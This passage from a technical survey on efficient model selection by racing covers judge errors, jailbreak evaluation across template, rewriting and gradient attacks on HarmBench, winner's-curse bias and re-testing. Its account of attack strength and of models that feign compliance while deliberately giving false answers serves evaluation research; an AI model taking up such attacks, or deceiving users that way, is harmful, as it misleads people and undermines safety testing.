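Model S is more robust, but T appears 7 points better. After about 370 requests, T's false lead reaches two standard errors, and further requests only make the race more likely to eliminate S.

Real judges do make uneven errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy varies with the attack, the model under test and the category of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues cite two judges that often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

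Results also depend on how harm is defined. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is correct enough to be useful. Of the earlier successes they sampled from three of four benchmarks, 22.1% to 51.0% did not meet this standard. They also collected 154 answers in which models appeared to comply but deliberately gave false information. Five other evaluation methods labelled 57% to 96% of these answers as jailbreaks, and their own method labelled 42%. A model that often responds this way would do badly in a race scored by an ordinary judge. That result is appropriate if the team wants refusals, but not if it only wants to avoid giving real help.

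In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a tester cannot correct the judge by collecting more of its verdicts unless the tester makes assumptions about the judge's bias. For any procedure that uses only judge scores, there are two situations in which the scores look exactly the same but different candidates are best. The procedure must therefore pick the wrong candidate at least half the time in one of them.

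Their remedy is to have people check a random sample of the answers. Let $F$ be the judge's label and $Y$ the human one, and let $A$ be 1 if a person checks the answer and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a check is $\pi$, the corrected result is

$$F + \frac{A}{\pi}(Y - F),$$

and its expected value is the true rate. As with the weighted choice of inputs described earlier, the tester may check doubtful answers more often, provided that every answer has some chance of a check and the formula uses the right probability for each. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related method that kept its error guarantee when the experimenters deliberately biased the judges. The guarantee comes from the random checks, and a poor judge only increases the number of human labels needed.

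Suppose people check 10% of the answers from S and T. If the two models' results are independent, separating the models by two standard errors, the standard used earlier, takes about 2,730 answers from each model, including 273 that people label. Without a judge, it would take 489 human labels per model, so the judge reduces human labeling by 44%.

A formal guarantee needs far more data. At a 10% checking rate, a corrected result can range from −9 to 10, so the Hoeffding interval is 19 times as wide as it is for a result of 0 or 1. After 1,000 requests with eight candidates, its half-width would be about 1.5, which is useless because the rate must lie between 0 and 1.

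### Risk as a function of attack compute

A success rate after ten attempts doesn't show how much work the attacker had to do. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes plotting the success rate, which it calls risk, against the average computation used per request. It measures computation in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. One of its summary measures is the computation at which risk first reaches 50%.

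They tested ten models with up to three attacks, ten steps per attack and ten random seeds. One attack applies ready-made templates, another has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third uses the target's gradients to search for text to add. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk on the 200 requests of HarmBench, with the risk after ten steps in brackets:

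| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, supervised training | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu3-8B, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

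The three Tulu3 models come from successive stages of one training process, and the earliest is the most robust under every attack. A team choosing among its own models should therefore include earlier versions in the race as well as the final one.

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Which of the two is more robust depends on the attack. SafeRL is weaker under the gradient attack at every level of computation, but slightly stronger under template attacks. Under the rewriting attack, Qwen3-4B has the lower risk at first, but SafeRL does later.

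When the risk curves cross, early elimination can drop the more robust model. A race that gave both models a few rewriting steps and kept the one with the lower risk would drop SafeRL, even though SafeRL's final risk is 75% and Qwen3-4B's is 98%. The safe rule for nested attacks avoids this mistake. Once SafeRL has been through all ten steps, the tester can drop Qwen3-4B as soon as its risk passes 75%.

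The computation measure favors larger models because each attack step on them takes more computation. Under the gradient attack, reaching 50% risk took 20 times as much computation for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as for the 0.5-billion version. Most of that increase probably comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters. Evaluators should therefore report the number of steps too.

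A judge's errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to fail on about 40% of requests within ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues used one language model as the judge and acknowledge that its errors limit their results. A person or a second judge should confirm any successful attack found through repeated attempts before it counts in the race.

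### A race for language models

The closest published work on safety reduces the number of requests instead of the number of models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) use results from models that others have already tested to estimate how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. They then choose the most informative items for each new model. They needed at least 80% fewer evaluations on every benchmark where they could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full results. That threshold is not strict enough for choosing the best model, because the best of ten models could fall to fourth place and the correlation would still be 0.93.

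Researchers have used bandit methods to choose among language models on qualities other than adversarial robustness. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models more often, which ranked the top models better than equal testing did in simulations on translation data. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) applies elimination to combinations of models for AI agents. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) concerns jailbreaks, but it divides a budget among attacks rather than candidate models.

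A race on robustness could combine these ideas with the earlier elimination rules:

1. Fix the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of a harmful answer. Use attacks that nobody developed on any of the candidates.
2. Test all candidates on the same requests in random order, in blocks that contain every category of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach 50% risk on SafeRL varied about fivefold between categories.
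3. Have people label a random sample of each candidate's answers, and use it to estimate how far the judge's score could be off.
4. Drop a candidate on judge scores only if its deficit is too large for judge error and chance to explain. If the judge could be off by 10 points for any model, the measured gap must exceed 20 points plus the usual allowance for sampling error.
5. For the last two or three candidates, have people label every answer, and adapt the strongest available attacks to each model with the same budget.

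## Checking the winner and measuring the saving

The winner's score from the race is usually too high, so the winner needs one more test, on inputs that played no part in choosing it. Any estimate of the computation saved by the race should account for this extra test.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose five models all have a true robust accuracy of 0.68, and a tester scores each one on 200 inputs, drawn separately for each model. Each score has a standard error of 0.033, so the highest of the five averages about 0.72. Each score is an unbiased estimate by itself, but picking the highest favours the model with the luckiest inputs, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

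The size of the bias for $K$ equally good models follows from a result by de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. With independent results, it is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma\,g(K)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result (0.466 here) and $g(K)$ is the average of the largest of $K$ independent standard normal values. For five models $g$ is 1.163, so the bias is 0.038. Other cases, again with a true robust accuracy of 0.68, come out as follows:

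| Tied models | Bias with 200 inputs | Bias with 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 98 | 8.2 points | 3.7 points |

Testing all the models on the same inputs reduces the bias, because an easy set of inputs then raises every score together. If each pair of the five models disagreed on 8% of inputs, as A and B do in the running example, the bias with 200 inputs would be 1.6 points instead of 3.8.

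Real differences between the models reduce the winner's curse further. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two meanings of the term: how far the top score exceeds the best candidate's true value, and how far it exceeds the selected candidate's own true value. The second is larger by the expected regret, and it matters more to a team about to deploy the selected model. For A and B after 1,000 shared inputs, even the second is only about 0.03 points.

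A tester can estimate the bias from the spread of the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives it as $(1-h^2)\,s\,g(K)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. For Le and Cao's ten Mars networks at $\varepsilon = 0.0006$, where chance could explain most of the spread, the best score could be about 6 points too high. For the ten MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which really did differ, the formula gives just over 1 point. The formula applies to inputs not previously used for selection. Reusing one test set for several races can add more bias.

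Stopping early also raises scores. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the example of testing one option until its first success. A model with a true robust accuracy of 0.68 would then score 0.82 on average. But they show that testing promising options more often makes the average for any given option too low. A model with an unlucky start drops out and keeps its poor score, while a model with a lucky start is tested on more inputs, which tend to pull its average back down. The final scores of a race therefore tend to be too high for the winner and too low for the models dropped along the way.

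### Re-testing the last survivors

The remedy is to set some inputs aside before the race, then test the last two or three models on them with the strongest available attack or verifier. *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization* takes a similar approach after a search among simulated systems, using the data already collected to screen out the clearly inferior systems and new samples to compare the rest.

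If the tester names the winner before looking at the new results, the winner's new score has no selection bias. Using the new results to choose between two finalists brings back some of the bias, but at most half a percentage point if there are 500 inputs and the finalists' results differ on 8% of them.

Testing on new inputs can't make up for a weak attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier attached, using 10 and then 200 steps of projected gradient descent. ViT-B/16 withstood the short attack on 60.1% of the images it classified correctly, but the long attack on only 8.4%. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. Scores under the short attack did not predict how much more an encoder would lose under the long one (rank correlation −0.006).

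Huang and colleagues found that a quantity they call drift gives a better warning. Drift is how much further ten steps reduce the correct class's lead over its nearest rival than one step does, divided by the reduction that the gradient predicts for one step. If one step reduces the lead by 0.9, ten steps reduce it by 1.5 and the gradient predicted 1.0, the drift is 0.6. An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the number of points it later lost. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would catch 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing those with the highest short-attack scores would catch five, about as many as a random choice. These were general-purpose encoders attacked with very small perturbations, and most adversarially trained models lose far less under a stronger attack.

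The long attack took 41.03 GPU hours for the 42 encoders and the short one 2.15. At that rate, running the long attack on three finalists takes longer than running the short attack on the whole field, so the team should reserve computation for the re-test before the race starts. The amount to reserve is

$$\text{finalists} \times \text{new inputs} \times \text{computation per strong evaluation}.$$

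The number of new inputs depends on how precise the final score has to be. For a score near 0.70, 500 inputs give a 95% margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. Suppose that in the running example the strong attack takes three times as much computation as the race's attack, and the team has enough computation for 6,000 race evaluations. Testing two finalists on 500 inputs with the strong attack uses the equivalent of 2 × 500 × 3 = 3,000 evaluations. The remaining 3,000 are just enough for the corrected race with McNemar's test, which used about 2,900.

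When there are no inputs to spare for a fresh test, the winner's confidence interval can be corrected using the data that selected it, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) show in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. With five models and 200 inputs each, an ordinary 95% interval extends about 6.5 points either side of the score, and an interval that allows for a choice among all five extends about 8.5. Their "zoom correction" is never wider than the wider interval, and it approaches the narrower one when the winner is far ahead. Applying it to a race requires error bounds that remain valid under repeated checking. The winner's interval from a Hoeffding race is valid without correction, but after 1,000 inputs it is still twice as wide as the interval from 500 new ones.

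### Auditing a race by replay

A team that expects to run many races can try out its design on models it has already tested. Birattari and colleagues did this for F-Race with stored results, and König repeated each baseline over 200 random input orders. The audit takes four steps:

1. Test every earlier model on every input once. Store each result and the computation it took, including timeouts.
2. Shuffle the inputs and run the race by looking up the stored results.
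3. Record the selected model, its regret, whether the race dropped the best model, and the total computation for the cells it used.
4. Repeat with several hundred orders, and report the error rate, the average cost, and both the average and the largest regret.

Fifty orders are too few to demonstrate a low error rate. If none of them produces an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still almost 6%. With 300 orders and no errors, the bound falls to about 1%. To test the selected model on unseen inputs, the tester can race on half of the stored inputs and compute regret on the other half.

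In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) replayed stored results for 395 language models on six benchmarks of ordinary accuracy, using 50 orders for each benchmark. Their method runs a bet for each ordered pair of models, much like the betting race described earlier, and reports only the rankings that the bets support. One of 900 runs contained a false statement, far below the permitted 5%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, identifying the top three models took 6.2% of a full evaluation with all 395 models and 31% with only the best twenty.

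The saving in a replay therefore depends heavily on which models are in it. If the old models varied widely and the new ones are all close to the best, the replay will overestimate the saving. Removing the weak models from the table and replaying the race among the strong ones gives a more cautious estimate. Only a pilot on the new models can show whether the stored attack fails on a new kind of defence or the verifier is slow on a new architecture.

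Tuning the elimination rule on the same table also makes it look better than it is. *ROAR* (2026) replays stored runs from AI research systems to test a policy for dividing a budget among restarts. When fitted and tested on the same runs, the policy beat current practice in 11 of 12 configurations. When it was fitted on half the runs and tested on the other half, the gain was smaller but stayed positive in 10. A team should likewise tune its rule on some of its earlier models and replay it on others.

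### Signs that a race has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The winner changes with the input order | The leaders are close, or the rule drops models too early | Delay the first elimination; if the winner still changes, report a tie |
| A dropped model beats the winner on re-test | The dropped model had unlucky early inputs | Return it to the race and test it on all the inputs |
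| Scores fall sharply under the stronger attack | The race's attack was too short, or a model masks its gradients | Re-test every dropped model whose last score exceeds the leader's new one |
| Most survivors are tied | The test set is too small for the gaps | Return the whole set and choose on other grounds |
| One model causes most timeouts | The verifier handles its architecture badly | Limit its total time, attack its unsolved inputs and report a range |

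Checking a second input order takes less computation than a second race, because the survivors already have results on every input. In the running example, the corrected race used 2,000 of its 2,900 evaluations on A and B. A second order would need at most about 900 new evaluations, all on the other six candidates.

The tester has to include a dropped model in the re-test to detect a wrong elimination, preferably the last one dropped. Under the paired rates assumed for F-Race, C would beat A by chance about 4% of the time on 100 new inputs and almost never on 500. If C did beat A on 500 new inputs, the tester should suspect the elimination rule or the attack.

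When several survivors are tied, the team can return a set that probably contains the best model. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, give a way to build one. For each candidate, the tester uses half of the inputs to find its strongest rival, then runs a one-sided paired test against that rival on the other half. The set contains every candidate that isn't significantly worse than its rival. Each candidate is tested only once, so the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of candidates, and with enough inputs the set includes any given best model at least 95% of the time. If A, B and C all had results on 1,000 inputs, C would almost always drop out and B would stay slightly more than half the time. This method is for a single look at a fixed set of inputs, such as the re-test. A tester who wants to check during the race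 can use Khosravi and Huo's method, which groups the models into tiers and can also certify that a model is among the best $k$.

The team still has to choose one model from the set to deploy. Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, note that researchers may prefer a simpler type of model when it performs as well as a complex one. For robust classifiers, ordinary accuracy is usually a better first tie-breaker than simplicity, because adversarial training lowers it so much. Bunzel found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, about 7.6 points below comparable models without adversarial training.

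Suppose B's ordinary accuracy is 5 points higher than A's and its robust accuracy is 2 points lower. If attackers alter a share $q$ of the inputs, B classifies more inputs correctly overall if $5(1-q) > 2q$, which holds for any $q$ below 71%. If ordinary accuracy is also tied, the team can take the model that runs fastest or uses the least memory. It should choose the tie-breaker before the race, so that nobody can pick one that favours the model they prefer.

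### What to report

Someone who wants to check or repeat the race needs to know:

- the candidates, including any that the team excluded beforehand
- the inputs, how the team drew them, and their order or the random seed behind it
- the elimination rule, its permitted error, and when the team applied it
- the norm, perturbation size, attack steps and restarts, or the verifier, its time limit and the hardware
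- the total computation, including timeouts, crashed runs and the re-test
- the baseline for any claimed speed-up.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist for attacks, under which evaluators should adapt attacks to the model, use several different kinds, and check that each attack has converged. The report should also include any shortcut and an estimate of its effect on the scores, as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* does for its reduced version of AutoAttack. *RobustBench* has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, so users can see when AutoAttack's figure is too high.

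A speed-up is hard to interpret without its baseline. In their abstract, König and colleagues give theirs as verification on "the complete testing sets", which meant 100 images per network rather than the 10,000 in each dataset's standard test set. Their speed-ups would be smaller if measured against F-Race.

In the running example, the corrected race takes 2,900 evaluations, compared with 8,000 for an exhaustive evaluation, a 2.8-fold saving. But both winners need a re-test. Adding the equivalent of 3,000 evaluations to each total gives 5,900 and 11,000, which reduces the saving to 1.9-fold. The race can also be compared with equal testing that uses the same computation. With 2,900 evaluations, the tester could try all eight candidates on about 362 inputs each, and B would outscore A about 9% of the time. The race tests both on all 1,000 inputs, which reduces that chance to 1.2%.
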